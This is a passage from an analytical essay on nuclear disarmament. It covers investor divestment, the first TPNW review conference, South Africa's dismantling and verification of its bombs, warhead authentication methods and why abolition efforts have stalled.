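Campaigners have had more success with investors. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and ICAN publish regular reports on the banks, insurers and funds that finance companies involved in making nuclear weapons. They counted 338 such institutions in 2021 and 260 in 2025. Some investors that divested gave reasons similar to the campaigners'. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons producers, citing changes in society, including internationally.

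The amount invested did not fall with the number of investors. The 2021 report put it at $685 billion. The 2025 report found about $514 billion in shares and bonds and a further $270 billion in loans and underwriting. These totals are a poor measure of support for nuclear weapons, because they rise with the stock market and include investment in companies such as Boeing and Airbus, which earn most of their money from other products. But they suggest that when one fund sells its shares, another buys them. No nuclear-armed state is known to have delayed a weapons programme because a contractor could not raise capital.

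It is also hard to say how much of the divestment is due to the treaty. Norway's sovereign wealth fund began excluding companies that make nuclear weapons more than a decade before 2017. The treaty gave managers of later funds a clear legal standard to cite when justifying an exclusion to a board. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, however, European governments have been urging investors to put more money into defence companies, many of which do nuclear work.

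### Arsenals and spending since 2017

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from just under 15,000 at the beginning of 2017 to about 12,200. The decline came from dismantling retired weapons, not from the treaty, and the number available for use rose over the same period.

Spending has followed the same pattern. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $73 billion on nuclear forces in 2019 and just over $100 billion in 2024. Inflation accounts for a good part of the increase, and the estimates for China, Israel and North Korea involve a lot of guesswork, but spending has clearly not fallen.

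The treaty did not cause the nuclear build-up. China's new missile silos, Russia's war and the American modernisation programme all have other causes, and the ban's supporters never promised results within nine years. Still, their theory predicts some earlier signs, such as an ally leaving a nuclear-sharing arrangement or a parliament refusing to fund a weapon because it considers the weapon illegitimate. So far, only investors have clearly changed their behaviour. The most important question is whether allies would distance themselves from nuclear weapons, and the evidence suggests that they are not doing so.

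### The landmine precedent

Supporters often compare the treaty with the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines, which influenced some countries that never joined. More than fifty countries once produced these mines. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, now lists about a dozen producers, and legal international sales have almost stopped. The United States did not join, but it has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, and for many years it neither made nor exported them.

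Even on these points, the precedent is less clear than it looks. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so it may have been responding to the public campaign that produced the ban rather than to the ban itself. Its restraint also had limits, since in late 2024 it agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, where Russia, also outside the treaty, had been laying them on a very large scale.

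In 2025 five members of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines decided to leave it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania formally left that December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and all said that the threat had grown and their armies needed every available means of slowing an invasion. Most of them had found the ban easy to keep for about two decades because they did not expect to need mines.

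Ukraine's case is the most relevant to the nuclear treaty. The landmine ban has the same wartime restriction on withdrawal as the prohibition treaty, so Ukraine could not lawfully leave while Russia was attacking it. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine ban's operation. The ban has no provision for suspension, and several members objected, but nobody could do much about it. A disarmed nuclear power under invasion would have far more reason to do the same.

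The withdrawals have not undone the landmine treaty. More than 160 countries remain in it, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Many countries that joined owned landmines and gave them up, whereas no member of the nuclear prohibition treaty has had a nuclear weapon to destroy since that treaty was adopted.

### The first Review Conference

The conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with the South African diplomat Xolisa Mabhongo as president. Its task was to review the treaty's first five years and agree on a programme for the next five. More than 100 parties, signatories and observers took part, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam propone prioridades de acción para impulsar la prohibición de armas nucleares*. The 2025 meeting was attended by 86 states.

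Delegates reviewed the 50 actions members had adopted in Vienna in 2022. They called for more members, a mechanism to verify disarmament, and help for victims of nuclear use and testing. They also raised newer worries, including the use of AI in nuclear command and control systems.

The fund for victims was the most practical item. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference* describes how Kazakhstan and Kiribati, both former test sites, have been developing the proposal together. The fund does not need any nuclear-armed state to join the treaty, although it would have much more money if the countries that carried out the tests contributed. France has not joined, but its National Assembly voted during the same week to expand support for survivors of French tests in Algeria and Polynesia, according to ICAN. France has had a compensation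 law since 2010, so the treaty may not have influenced the vote, but the vote did move French policy towards one of the treaty's aims.

Japan promoted a different approach that week. On 3 December the General Assembly adopted its annual resolution on a world without nuclear weapons by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The resolution is not binding, and about twice as many countries voted for it as have joined the prohibition treaty. The treaty's members were still meeting the next morning, and their own plan for the following five years was due that day, the last of the conference.

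## Whether zero could be verified and kept: South Africa and the harder cases

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. Its case shows that a state can eliminate its arsenal and that inspectors can become reasonably confident it has done so. But South Africa had only six bombs, a single plant that made the uranium for them and, by the end, a government that wanted the inspectors to succeed. Disarmament would be harder to carry out and verify in any of the nine nuclear-armed states.

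### Six bombs and part of a seventh

South African officials first studied nuclear explosives for use in mining. The government approved secret research in 1971, and in 1974 the prime minister redirected it towards a small deterrent, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Stumpf (1995), a nuclear official who later chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, dates the official change of purpose to about 1977. Even with the programme's records open, it's hard to say exactly when civil research became a weapons programme.

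The government felt threatened by the Cuban troops in Angola, who eventually numbered 50,000, and apartheid had left it without allies. In April 1978 it adopted a strategy with three phases. At first it would neither confirm nor deny having the bomb. If an attack threatened its territory, it would tell the United States or another power about the bomb in confidence, hoping for help. If no help came, it would announce the bomb publicly or test one underground. The government never went beyond the first phase.

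All six bombs were gun-type devices, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. The design is simple but needs a lot of uranium. Engineers completed the first device in November 1979, for a demonstration test, and the second in 1982. They completed four more between 1987 and 1989, and had made the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. Stumpf puts the whole programme's cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate.

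F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and almost immediately asked for a plan to dismantle the bombs. By then Cuba had agreed to withdraw from Angola and the Cold War was ending. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, De Klerk (1993) told parliament that the deterrent had become "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations. Joining the NPT would also restore South Africa's access to nuclear trade. Van Wyk and Möser (2019) argue that any explanation must include changes inside the country, after decades of struggle against apartheid, as well as the end of the Cold War. Some historians also suspect a motive De Klerk did not mention, that the white government did not want to leave the bomb to a successor led by the African National Congress.

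These reasons would not all apply elsewhere. South Africa had built its bombs mainly to draw in a great power, and it had no nuclear-armed rival. Once the Cubans agreed to leave, it gave up very little security by disarming. India or Pakistan would have to make the same decision while the other still had weapons.

### Dismantling in secret

The enrichment plant shut down on 1 February 1990, and De Klerk gave the written order to destroy the bombs on 26 February. Workers began dismantling the first device in July. They removed the uranium, melted it down and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that had produced it. They cut up or melted the sensitive metal parts and detonated the explosive parts. A retired professor of nuclear physics, W. L. Mouton, audited the process for the president.

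South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. The last of the weapons uranium reached the AEC during the night of 5 to 6 September, and the agreement that let in IAEA inspectors took effect on 16 September. The government still told nobody about the bombs. As Stumpf points out, it did not have to, because the NPT requires a new member to declare the nuclear material and facilities it has, not the weapons it used to have.

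The inspectors therefore spent more than a year checking South Africa's uranium without official confirmation that some of it had been in bombs. In 1992 they asked to see a military site at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert, where they found a corrugated metal building. Their hosts told them that the air force used it as a store and workshop, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). It was almost certainly the shed that Stumpf says South Africa built in 1987 over one of its two nuclear test shafts. South Africa never used the shafts, so the inspectors were right to report no evidence of nuclear testing there, but they left without learning what the site was for.

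Suspicion continued, and foreign governments and journalists alleged that South Africa was hiding some of its uranium. De Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993, which the CIA's *South Africa* (1993) called a bid to end international and domestic scrutiny. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reported that he defended the earlier denials, insisting "It wasn't a lie" because the aim had been to keep others uncertain.

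A week before the speech, De Klerk had ordered the destruction of the programme's technical documents, and his officials finished the day before he spoke. This kept bomb designs from spreading but destroyed evidence that inspectors could have used. The IAEA's team accepted the trade-off and recommended destroying most of what was left, including, after three months, the remaining records.

### Reconstructing fifteen years of enrichment

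Inspectors could count the uranium that South Africa showed them, but to find out whether that was all of it, they had to work out how much the country had ever made.

In principle this is simple bookkeeping. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant divides the uranium into a small amount of richer product and a large amount of depleted waste, called tails. Any uranium-235 that went in and is not in the tails should be in the product.

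South Africa had measured its enriched uranium precisely, but it considered the tails almost worthless and had not measured them well. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, shows how much this mattered. The plant produced about 370,600 kilograms of tails, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 per cent. The natural uranium had contained 0.711 per cent, so the plant had extracted roughly

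370,600 × (0.00711 − 0.00456) ≈ 945 kg of uranium-235.

But the average for the tails had a standard error of 0.071 percentage points, or 263 kilograms of uranium-235. Two standard errors, which cover about 95 per cent of the likely range, come to 526 kilograms. Cochran calculated that South Africa, which had built six bombs, had made enough highly enriched uranium for twelve Hiroshima-type bombs, or about 61 kilograms for each. The uncertainty in the waste was therefore equivalent to about nine bombs.

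The gap the inspectors found was much smaller. Cochran inferred from South African statements that it was between 88 and 105 kilograms, nearly enough for two bombs. The inspectors could not tell from the balance of inputs and outputs whether this was measurement error or a hidden stock.

The inspectors therefore also estimated what the plant could have produced. They reviewed thousands of operating records, including electricity consumption, the hours each section had run, and the chemical losses specific to the South African process. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from an American government laboratory, one inspector recalls finishing his estimate before he knew what South Africa had declared. The two matched. In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that South Africa had declared everything the plant could have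 made, a strong finding but well short of proof.

The team also checked uranium transfers between the AEC and the bomb factory, and compared serial numbers on surviving components with the factory's logbooks. In July 1993 inspectors watched engineers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete. The PNNL conversations describe an early attempt that failed because the falling sand trapped air, which blew sand back out of the top of the shaft.

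South Africa had kept records for fifteen years, although safeguards agreements require only five, and the people who had run the plant were available to explain them. The inspector in the PNNL conversations thought the inspections would have had no chance of success without this cooperation. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors concluded from samples in 1992 that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993, twelve days before De Klerk's speech, it announced that it would leave the NPT.

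South Africa also kept the uranium from its bombs, which was the hardest material to produce. It held the uranium under inspection and planned to use it to make medical isotopes.

### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

Three other countries gave up nuclear weapons in the same decade, but they had inherited theirs. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and fewer than 100 in Belarus. All three joined the NPT, and by November 1996 they had sent the warheads to Russia. No international inspectors confirmed what Russia did with them. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

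Ukraine is weaker evidence that a country should never give up the bomb than opponents of disarmament often claim, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine had a large missile industry and could probably have gained control of some weapons eventually. But it had no plant for replacing ageing warheads, and it would have faced pressure from both Washington and Moscow while its economy was collapsing. If it had tried to keep the weapons, it might have been isolated or attacked much earlier. Even so, any government considering disarmament can see that Russia broke a written promise to a country that had disarmed, and that the other two signatories did not fight to uphold it. Belarus has since agreed to host Russian nuclear weapons again.

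### Declarations and past production

Disarming the United States or Russia would begin, as in South Africa, with a declaration listing sites and their contents. Inspectors could test it by visiting a random selection of those sites and comparing what they found with the list. A few dozen visits would probably expose a list that was wrong in many places, but they would not detect ten warheads in a building left off the list.

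Inspectors looking for those would again have to reconstruct past production, this time for an industry that ran for decades at many sites. One method, called nuclear archaeology, measures how neutrons have changed trace elements in the structure of an old reactor. It can show how much plutonium certain types of reactor have made to within several per cent. But when a country has produced a lot of plutonium, an error of several per cent is still a large amount, as the American accounts illustrate.

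In 2012 the US Department of Energy published a balance of all the plutonium that the government had produced or acquired by 2009, about 111.7 tonnes. After subtracting known uses and losses, the stock on hand was 2.4 tonnes smaller than the books implied. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, allowing for losses in manufacture, so

2,400 kg ÷ 8 kg = 300 weapons.

That is more than Britain's arsenal. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the IAEA's figure is about eight times too high for a modern design. If so, the missing plutonium is enough for around 2,400 weapons. There is no evidence that anybody stole or hid it. Most of the gap probably comes from old measurement errors, poor estimates of plutonium in waste, and material stuck in pipes. But even though the American books balance to within about 2 per cent, a rival government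 would still have to trust Washington that the missing plutonium had not been kept for 300 bombs. Independent estimates of Russia's weapons plutonium are uncertain by about eight tonnes, or 1,000 weapons at the IAEA's figure.

### Recognising a warhead without seeing inside it

Inspectors also need to know that an object going to the dismantling plant is a real warhead and not a dummy. They cannot look inside, because the owner wants to keep the design secret and the NPT forbids sharing it with states that have no nuclear weapons. The closed-area model that the prohibition treaty's members have studied largely avoids this problem, but only for a state that is giving up everything. The large arsenals would take many years to dismantle, and for most of that time the other governments would want to know that the warheads leaving service were genuine.

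One approach is to check a few properties, such as whether the object contains more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium. An electronic "information barrier" processes the detector's measurements and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Both sides must trust the electronics. The owner fears that the device might record too much, and the inspector fears that the owner might have rigged it to show green.

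A second approach compares each object with a reference warhead, which inspectors might choose at random from a missile on duty. In 2014 physicists at Princeton proposed a way to do this without ever recording secret information. Inspectors would send neutrons through the object and count how many reached each detector behind it. Before the test, the owner would secretly load each detector with just enough counts for a genuine warhead to bring them all to the same total. That uniform result would reveal nothing about the warhead's design, while a fake would leave a visible pattern.

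The owner could try to load one set of detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector would choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object being inspected. A cheat would have an even chance of passing one test and a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. The team demonstrated the principle in 2016 with simple arrangements of metal cubes.

Governments and scientists have tested ways to verify warheads since the 1960s. In a 1967 American exercise, inspectors were better at telling real weapons from fakes when they got closer, but they also saw more classified information. In 1989 Cochran led a team that took a radiation detector aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and confirmed that a missile carried a nuclear warhead, though the measurements also contained clues to its design. The United States, Russia and the IAEA jointly developed information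 barriers from 1996 to 2002, then stopped without putting them to use.

Most of the later work has involved mock-ups. In joint exercises that Britain and Norway began in 2007, Norway played the nuclear-armed state and a cobalt source stood in for the warhead. A partnership that the United States helped launch in 2014 has brought together more than 25 countries. Russia and China observed some of its early meetings but did not stay. In 2023 researchers at a former Swiss missile base practised a simpler task, confirming that containers held no nuclear weapons.

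No treaty has yet used any of these methods to authenticate a warhead. Under New START, inspectors could use radiation detectors only to confirm that an object Russia or the United States had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. These checks ended when the treaty's inspections stopped in 2020. The technical problem looks solvable, but nobody has shown that the Russian or American military would let a foreign inspector use the equipment on a real weapon.

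### Why a small hidden stock matters more at zero

Authentication applies only to warheads that a state presents for inspection. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, observed that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, or could be hidden at the bottom of a well, where the water would block its radiation. He thought a government would doubt its ability to hide some plutonium only if it feared a whistle-blower.

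Inspectors are much better at finding production than storage. A working reactor gives off heat, and an enrichment plant can leave traces of uranium in the surrounding dust, but stored material made decades ago gives off almost nothing that inspectors could detect from a distance. Many modern warheads need upkeep because they contain tritium, half of which decays in about twelve years, but South Africa's simpler bombs contained none. Whistle-blowers have sometimes come forward, as when the technician Mordechai Vanunu exposed Israel's programme in 1986, but by then Israel had probably had the bomb for nearly twenty years.

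Ten hidden warheads would add less than 0.3 per cent to the usable American stockpile. In a disarmed world they would be the only warheads, which was the danger Poindexter described to Reagan in 1986.

A simple calculation shows what this does to inspection. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others catch it in time to respond. If d is the chance of timely detection, cheating brings an average return of

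(1 − d) × G − d × L.

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which happens when

d > G / (G + L).

| Situation | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few extra warheads above a limit | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| The only warheads in a disarmed world | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| The same, with weaker punishment | 90 | 5 | 95% |

The values are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. As the gain from cheating grows, a modest inspection system that would be good enough for a limit becomes inadequate for a ban. Punishment also becomes harder at zero, because a state caught cheating late may already have bombs to resist with. Goodby and Pifer, in *Creating the Conditions for a World without Nuclear Weapons*, therefore list "an enforcement mechanism with teeth" as a separate condition from verification. They also want states to be able to protect their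 vital interests by non-nuclear means, which would reduce the gain from cheating.

The gain may be smaller than assumed in the table. To benefit from ten secret bombs, a government would have to reveal them, and every other former nuclear power would then start rebuilding. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union still blockaded Berlin in 1948. But Japan surrendered within days of the second atomic bomb in 1945, so a government that feared defeat might well think a handful of weapons worth the risk.

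### Schelling's race and Schell's answer

Schelling thought zero would be dangerous even if every government disarmed honestly, because none could give up the knowledge of how to build a bomb. He compared this with the Swiss army, which barely exists on an ordinary day but could assemble within a day. In his view, whether a country "has" the bomb depends on how many it could make and how quickly. The United States needed about five years to build its first two, but India, which has built them before, might need only weeks to do it again.

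Schelling argued that in a serious crisis, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild their nuclear weapons, and would start rebuilding its own. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' laboratories or demand that they submit to inspection. Countries would therefore keep plans ready at all times for rearming quickly and attacking one another's facilities. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote. He also noted that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, and that the Second World War led to their invention and use within six years.

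Fear of this kind makes the condition for deterring a cheat stricter. Suppose a government expects to lose F if it stays honest while a rival rearms, and that rearming in secret would protect it from this loss. Cheating now has to be worse than −F to be unattractive, so the condition becomes

d > (G + F) / (G + L).

With G at 90 and L at 10, an F of 5 raises the required chance of detection from 90 to 95 per cent. Once F reaches 10, even certain detection does not deter the government, which would rather accept the punishment than be the only one unarmed.

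The American writer Jonathan Schell had proposed an answer 25 years earlier in his book *The Abolition* (1984). He agreed that nobody could abolish the knowledge of how to build the weapons, but thought this knowledge could make abolition stable. If each former nuclear power could rebuild within weeks, a cheat would soon face retaliation and would have gained nothing. The threat to rearm would then replace the threat to launch as the deterrent. Schell would also have allowed defences against a few concealed missiles, much as Reagan had in mind for SDI.

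Schelling took this possibility seriously and had written about deterrence under total disarmament as early as 1962. In 2009 he acknowledged that disarmed states might deter one another by promising to match any rearmament, or might agree in a crisis to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection. But he doubted that anyone had worked out whether this would hold in a war. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to his article, Bollfrass (2009) says Schelling's argument rests on the "seemingly limitless power" of nuclear weapons, which would make them irresistible in a crisis. If a few bombs could not decide a war, states would have much less reason to race for them.

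The stability of Schell's arrangement depends mostly on how well the means of rebuilding could survive an attack. To have a second-strike capability, a country would need factories that could survive a first strike, as missile submarines can now. If its bomb factories stood in two or three known places, the first state to rearm could destroy them, and Schelling's race would follow. If the country had spread them across many protected sites, a rival would gain little from a head start of a few days.

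Protecting a country's ability to rearm from attack would make disarmament harder to verify. Inspectors want fissile material kept in a few places where they can watch it, while a government worried about attack would want it spread across many places that its rivals could not find. Article 4 of the prohibition treaty requires a disarming state to eliminate its weapons programme irreversibly, so a country that complied would lose much of the capacity to rearm that Schell relied on for deterrence. A limited number of hardened and monitored sites might be a possible compromise, but no government has proposed one in any detail.

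Schelling supported deep cuts and objected only to eliminating the last weapons. He argued that the "nuclear quiet" of 2009 was too valuable to trade for a world in which former nuclear powers worried constantly about a race to rearm. His description of the dangers at zero still holds, but his case for stopping short of zero is weaker now. It relied on there being no sign of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers, and China's build-up and Russia's nuclear threats have since made the world much less quiet.

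## Why the efforts stopped short of abolition

This table compares the efforts that fell short with South Africa's disarmament, in the last row.

| Effort | Who proposed it | Nuclear-armed states taking part | What inspectors would verify | What blocked it | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | The only one at the time | Atomic facilities and materials worldwide | Soviet refusal of controls; American refusal to disarm before them | No agreement |
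| Reykjavik, 1986 | Gorbachev and Reagan | The two largest | Principle agreed, no details | SDI, then the American military and Britain | INF Treaty, START I |
| NPT Article VI, since 1970 | Mexico and other states without the weapons | Five as parties, four outside | Nothing specified for disarmament | No deadline or judge; reluctance of the nuclear-weapon states | A permanent treaty against the spread of the bomb |
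| Global Zero, from 2008 | Former officials and campaigners | None adopted the plan; two endorsed the goal | Every warhead and all fissile material | American and Russian cuts stalled; China's arsenal grew | A detailed timetable |
| Prohibition treaty, 2017 | States without the weapons, with ICAN | None | Elimination of arsenals and weapons programmes | Nuclear-armed states and their allies stayed out | A ban with 75 parties |
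| South Africa, 1989–93 | Its president | South Africa alone | Past uranium production | Nothing | Six bombs dismantled, the uranium under inspection |

### Fear of cheating

A few hidden warheads would matter far more if all others had been eliminated than if arsenals were only limited, so many people assume that fear of cheating prevents abolition. Governments have some reason for this fear. New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control* argues that Russia violated the INF Treaty for most of a decade by secretly testing and fielding banned missiles, though Russia denied it.

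Fear of cheating helps explain the failure of the Baruch Plan, because the United States would not give up its bombs until controls existed. It explains much less about the later efforts, none of which came close to shrinking arsenals so far that a dozen hidden warheads could have been decisive. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree because of a dispute over missile defence tests that the United States intended to carry out openly. Global Zero's plan failed at its first step, a cut to 1,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, which would have left both with plenty of weapons to respond if the other cheated.

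Cheating would be a serious problem at zero, but it's not the main reason the efforts since 1986 stopped where they did. A government might refuse to promise zero because it expects the last step to fail, but that gives it no reason to refuse measures that a cheat could not exploit, such as giving nuclear weapons a smaller role in its own doctrine. Governments have also gone without verification when they wanted to get rid of weapons. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons and destroy many of them, with no treaty and no inspectors.

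### Allies and extended deterrence

Allied governments helped stop two of the efforts. Thatcher opposed the Reykjavik proposals, and no country that relies on American nuclear protection has joined the prohibition treaty. Allies have also argued publicly against a ban. *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (Egeland 2021) quotes the Australian delegation to the United Nations, which rejected the proposed ban in 2015 and said that Australians "have a reputation as pragmatists, not ideologues".

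This explanation applies mainly to the United States. China, India, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons almost entirely for their own defence, and France built its force partly because it did not want to depend on an American promise. Allies have also generally accepted reductions that left American promises of nuclear protection in place, as when the United States removed all its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991 but continued to promise the country nuclear protection. Their objections are therefore more of an obstacle to elimination than to reductions.

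### Opposition at home

The Joint Chiefs helped end the proposal to eliminate ballistic missiles. According to Blanton and Savranskaya, Gorbachev told the Politburo after Reykjavik that his own generals "are hissing among themselves" over his concessions. Legislators have been an obstacle mainly in the United States. In 1999 the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, and in 2010 it approved New START only after Obama promised more money for the arsenal.

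Domestic opposition can also explain why governments made deep cuts but stopped short of zero. Egeland (2022), in *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, notes that weapons manufacturers have prospered while arsenals shrank, because each new generation of weapons costs more per unit. Egeland also sees an enormous difference between "dismantling British bombs and dismantling The British Bomb". Politicians can reduce an arsenal without telling voters that nuclear weapons are unnecessary, and British governments have even boasted of how small their force is.

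He defines a hard case of disarmament as a state giving up its whole arsenal despite having an active weapons industry and a public culture that values the weapons. South Africa meets only part of this definition. Its military and nuclear agencies resisted disarmament privately, but De Klerk could overrule them without a public argument because the government had never told voters that the bomb kept them safe.

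No country has yet disarmed in a hard case, so Egeland looks elsewhere for a comparison. He thinks the closest may be Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807, when campaigners defeated very large financial interests during a war with France. Although the comparison is useful on vested interests, it is weak on security, because ending its own slave trade did not expose Britain to attack by countries that continued theirs.

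Domestic opposition is also a poor explanation for China or North Korea, where no independent legislature could stop a leader who wanted to disarm. Even in democracies, the officials who plan foreign policy may want the weapons as much as the companies that build them do. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2020) describes how planners keep finding new uses for nuclear weapons, from strengthening alliances to insuring against an uncertain future.

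### Leaders and moments

Reykjavik depended on two people, and the Iran-Contra scandal weakened one of them within weeks. De Klerk was just as important in South Africa.

Changes of leader help explain when governments propose abolition, but not why the proposals keep failing. The nuclear-weapon states have not fulfilled Article VI under any American president since Nixon or any leader in Moscow since Brezhnev, even in the 1990s, when conditions were better than at any time before or since. *Nuclear Disarmament* recounts the Australian scholar Hedley Bull's argument that armaments are a consequence of political tension and not a cause of it. If tension were the only reason states kept nuclear weapons, the end of the Cold War should have brought the major powers close to abolition. They reduced their arsenals quickly, but all of them kept one.

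Egeland (2020), in *Who stole disarmament?*, rejects the idea that the world was once on course for abolition and later changed direction. He argues that the end of the Cold War gave nuclear weapons a new justification, as a hedge against "future uncertainties". Russia, for example, faced weaker threats from its neighbours than Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan did, yet it was the only one of the four to keep its Soviet weapons. Egeland attributes this to Russia's inherited position as a great power and a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Russia also had the launch codes, the factories and a force that could survive an attack, so its status is only part of the explanation.

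### Bans without the owners

The simplest reason the prohibition treaty has not reduced any arsenal is that the countries that voted for it had no nuclear weapons to give up. The non-nuclear-weapon states can likewise ask for disarmament under the NPT but cannot compel it. But the United States and the Soviet Union both took part in the negotiations of 1946 and 1986, and those failed too.

The nuclear-armed states also chose to stay out of the 2017 treaty negotiations. *A contestation of nuclear ontologies* (Ritchie, 2022) describes the treaty as resistance to "nuclear hegemony", the system of power and ideas that makes nuclear weapons seem normal. On that view, the treaty's supporters did not need the nuclear-armed states to take part, because the aim was to change what other people thought of the weapons.

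### What the weapons were for

None of the five explanations covers every case, but in each failure the owners relied on nuclear weapons for a purpose that the proposals offered no other way to serve. In 1986 NATO wanted nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet army, and Pakistan still wants them to offset India's. South Africa disarmed only after its bombs no longer had a purpose.

This explanation also has a weakness, because a government that wants to keep its weapons can always name a purpose for them. Britain and France kept their arsenals in the 1990s, after the Soviet threat that had justified them ended. Security needs probably explain why governments resist disarmament in dangerous periods, while habit, status and domestic interests explain why they keep their weapons when the danger passes.

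### The claim that management prevents abolition

Some critics blame the managed regime itself. The political scientists Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka use the term "nonproliferation complex" for the government agencies, think tanks, campaign groups and university programmes that work to limit nuclear danger. They argue that these organisations realised early on that demanding disarmament from the great powers would not work, and turned to smaller aims that governments and foundations would fund. In 1995, when the non-nuclear-weapon states could have made renewal of the NPT conditional on disarmament, leading members of the complex supported extending the treaty indefinitely.

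Egeland makes the related argument that the managed regime blocks abolition partly by satisfying the demand for action. In *The Road to Prohibition*, Egeland (2017) describes seemingly endless disarmament meetings that seldom lead to materially significant agreements. In *The Struggle for Abolition*, Egeland (2025) finds that new disarmament diplomacy usually follows a crisis of legitimacy, when many states stop accepting the existing arrangements as fair. According to *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*, Egel's (2025) review of the book, the nuclear-weapon states have sometimes ended such a crisis with institutional reforms and further promises to disarm.

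These concessions worked partly because the other states also wanted recognition as equals. In the 1970s many of them scorned SALT I, an American-Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, but welcomed its successor, SALT II, even though only the first entered into force. Egeland attributes the difference to changes in the diplomatic climate rather than to the contents of the agreements. Egel objects that this focus on recognition can lead people to undervalue real reductions that Washington and Moscow negotiated with each other.

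The managed regime may also make possession look legitimate. Tony Blair, as British prime minister, said the NPT "makes it absolutely clear that Britain has the right to possess nuclear weapons". The treaty does not say this, but its definition of a nuclear-weapon state gives the five governments an argument that Israel or North Korea cannot use.

If recognition under the NPT makes nuclear weapons easier to keep, states without it should be more likely to give them up. None of the five recognised states has disarmed. Five others have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, has given them up. This fits Egeland's argument, but the sample is tiny, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have kept their weapons without any help from the treaty.

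A deeper problem with Craig and Ruzicka's version is that they also argue that complete disarmament is impossible among sovereign states, because cheating would be too easy and too decisive, and that only a world government could solve the problem. If they are right, the nonproliferation complex cannot have prevented abolition by negotiation, which would have failed anyway. At most it distracted people from world government, which is even harder to achieve. Egeland's version avoids this problem because he thinks states can disarm if nuclear weapons become sufficiently stigmatised.

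### The claim that management was the achievement

Defenders of the managed regime can point to deep cuts, few new nuclear-armed states and no use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The cuts are the best documented of these, and they removed a huge surplus of weapons. But Egeland notes that those left could still cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests across much of the world.

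It is harder to credit the managed regime with the small number of nuclear-armed states. An article reposted by SomTribune cites John F. Kennedy's 1963 forecast that there might be 15 to 25 such states, and calls the NPT's norms and monitoring a key reason there are only nine. But the forecast may have been far too high to begin with, since Egeland finds that such predictions have consistently overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

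The countries that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons also had different reasons. West Germany faced fierce public opposition and American threats to abandon the alliance, which would have left it without extended deterrence. Sweden gave up its programme after a divisive domestic campaign, even though the Soviet Union was building up its arsenal nearby. The NPT and American protection probably deserve much of the credit, but so do voters and campaigners who opposed the bomb in their own countries.

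### How much was luck

The absence of nuclear war is the most important claim for the managed regime and the hardest to assess. If the risk of nuclear use in war is p each year, and stays the same, the chance of getting through n years without it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For the 81 years since 1945, and for the century ahead, this gives:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
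|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |

The 81 years without nuclear war since 1945 are therefore not enough to tell whether the managed regime is quite safe or would probably fail within a century.

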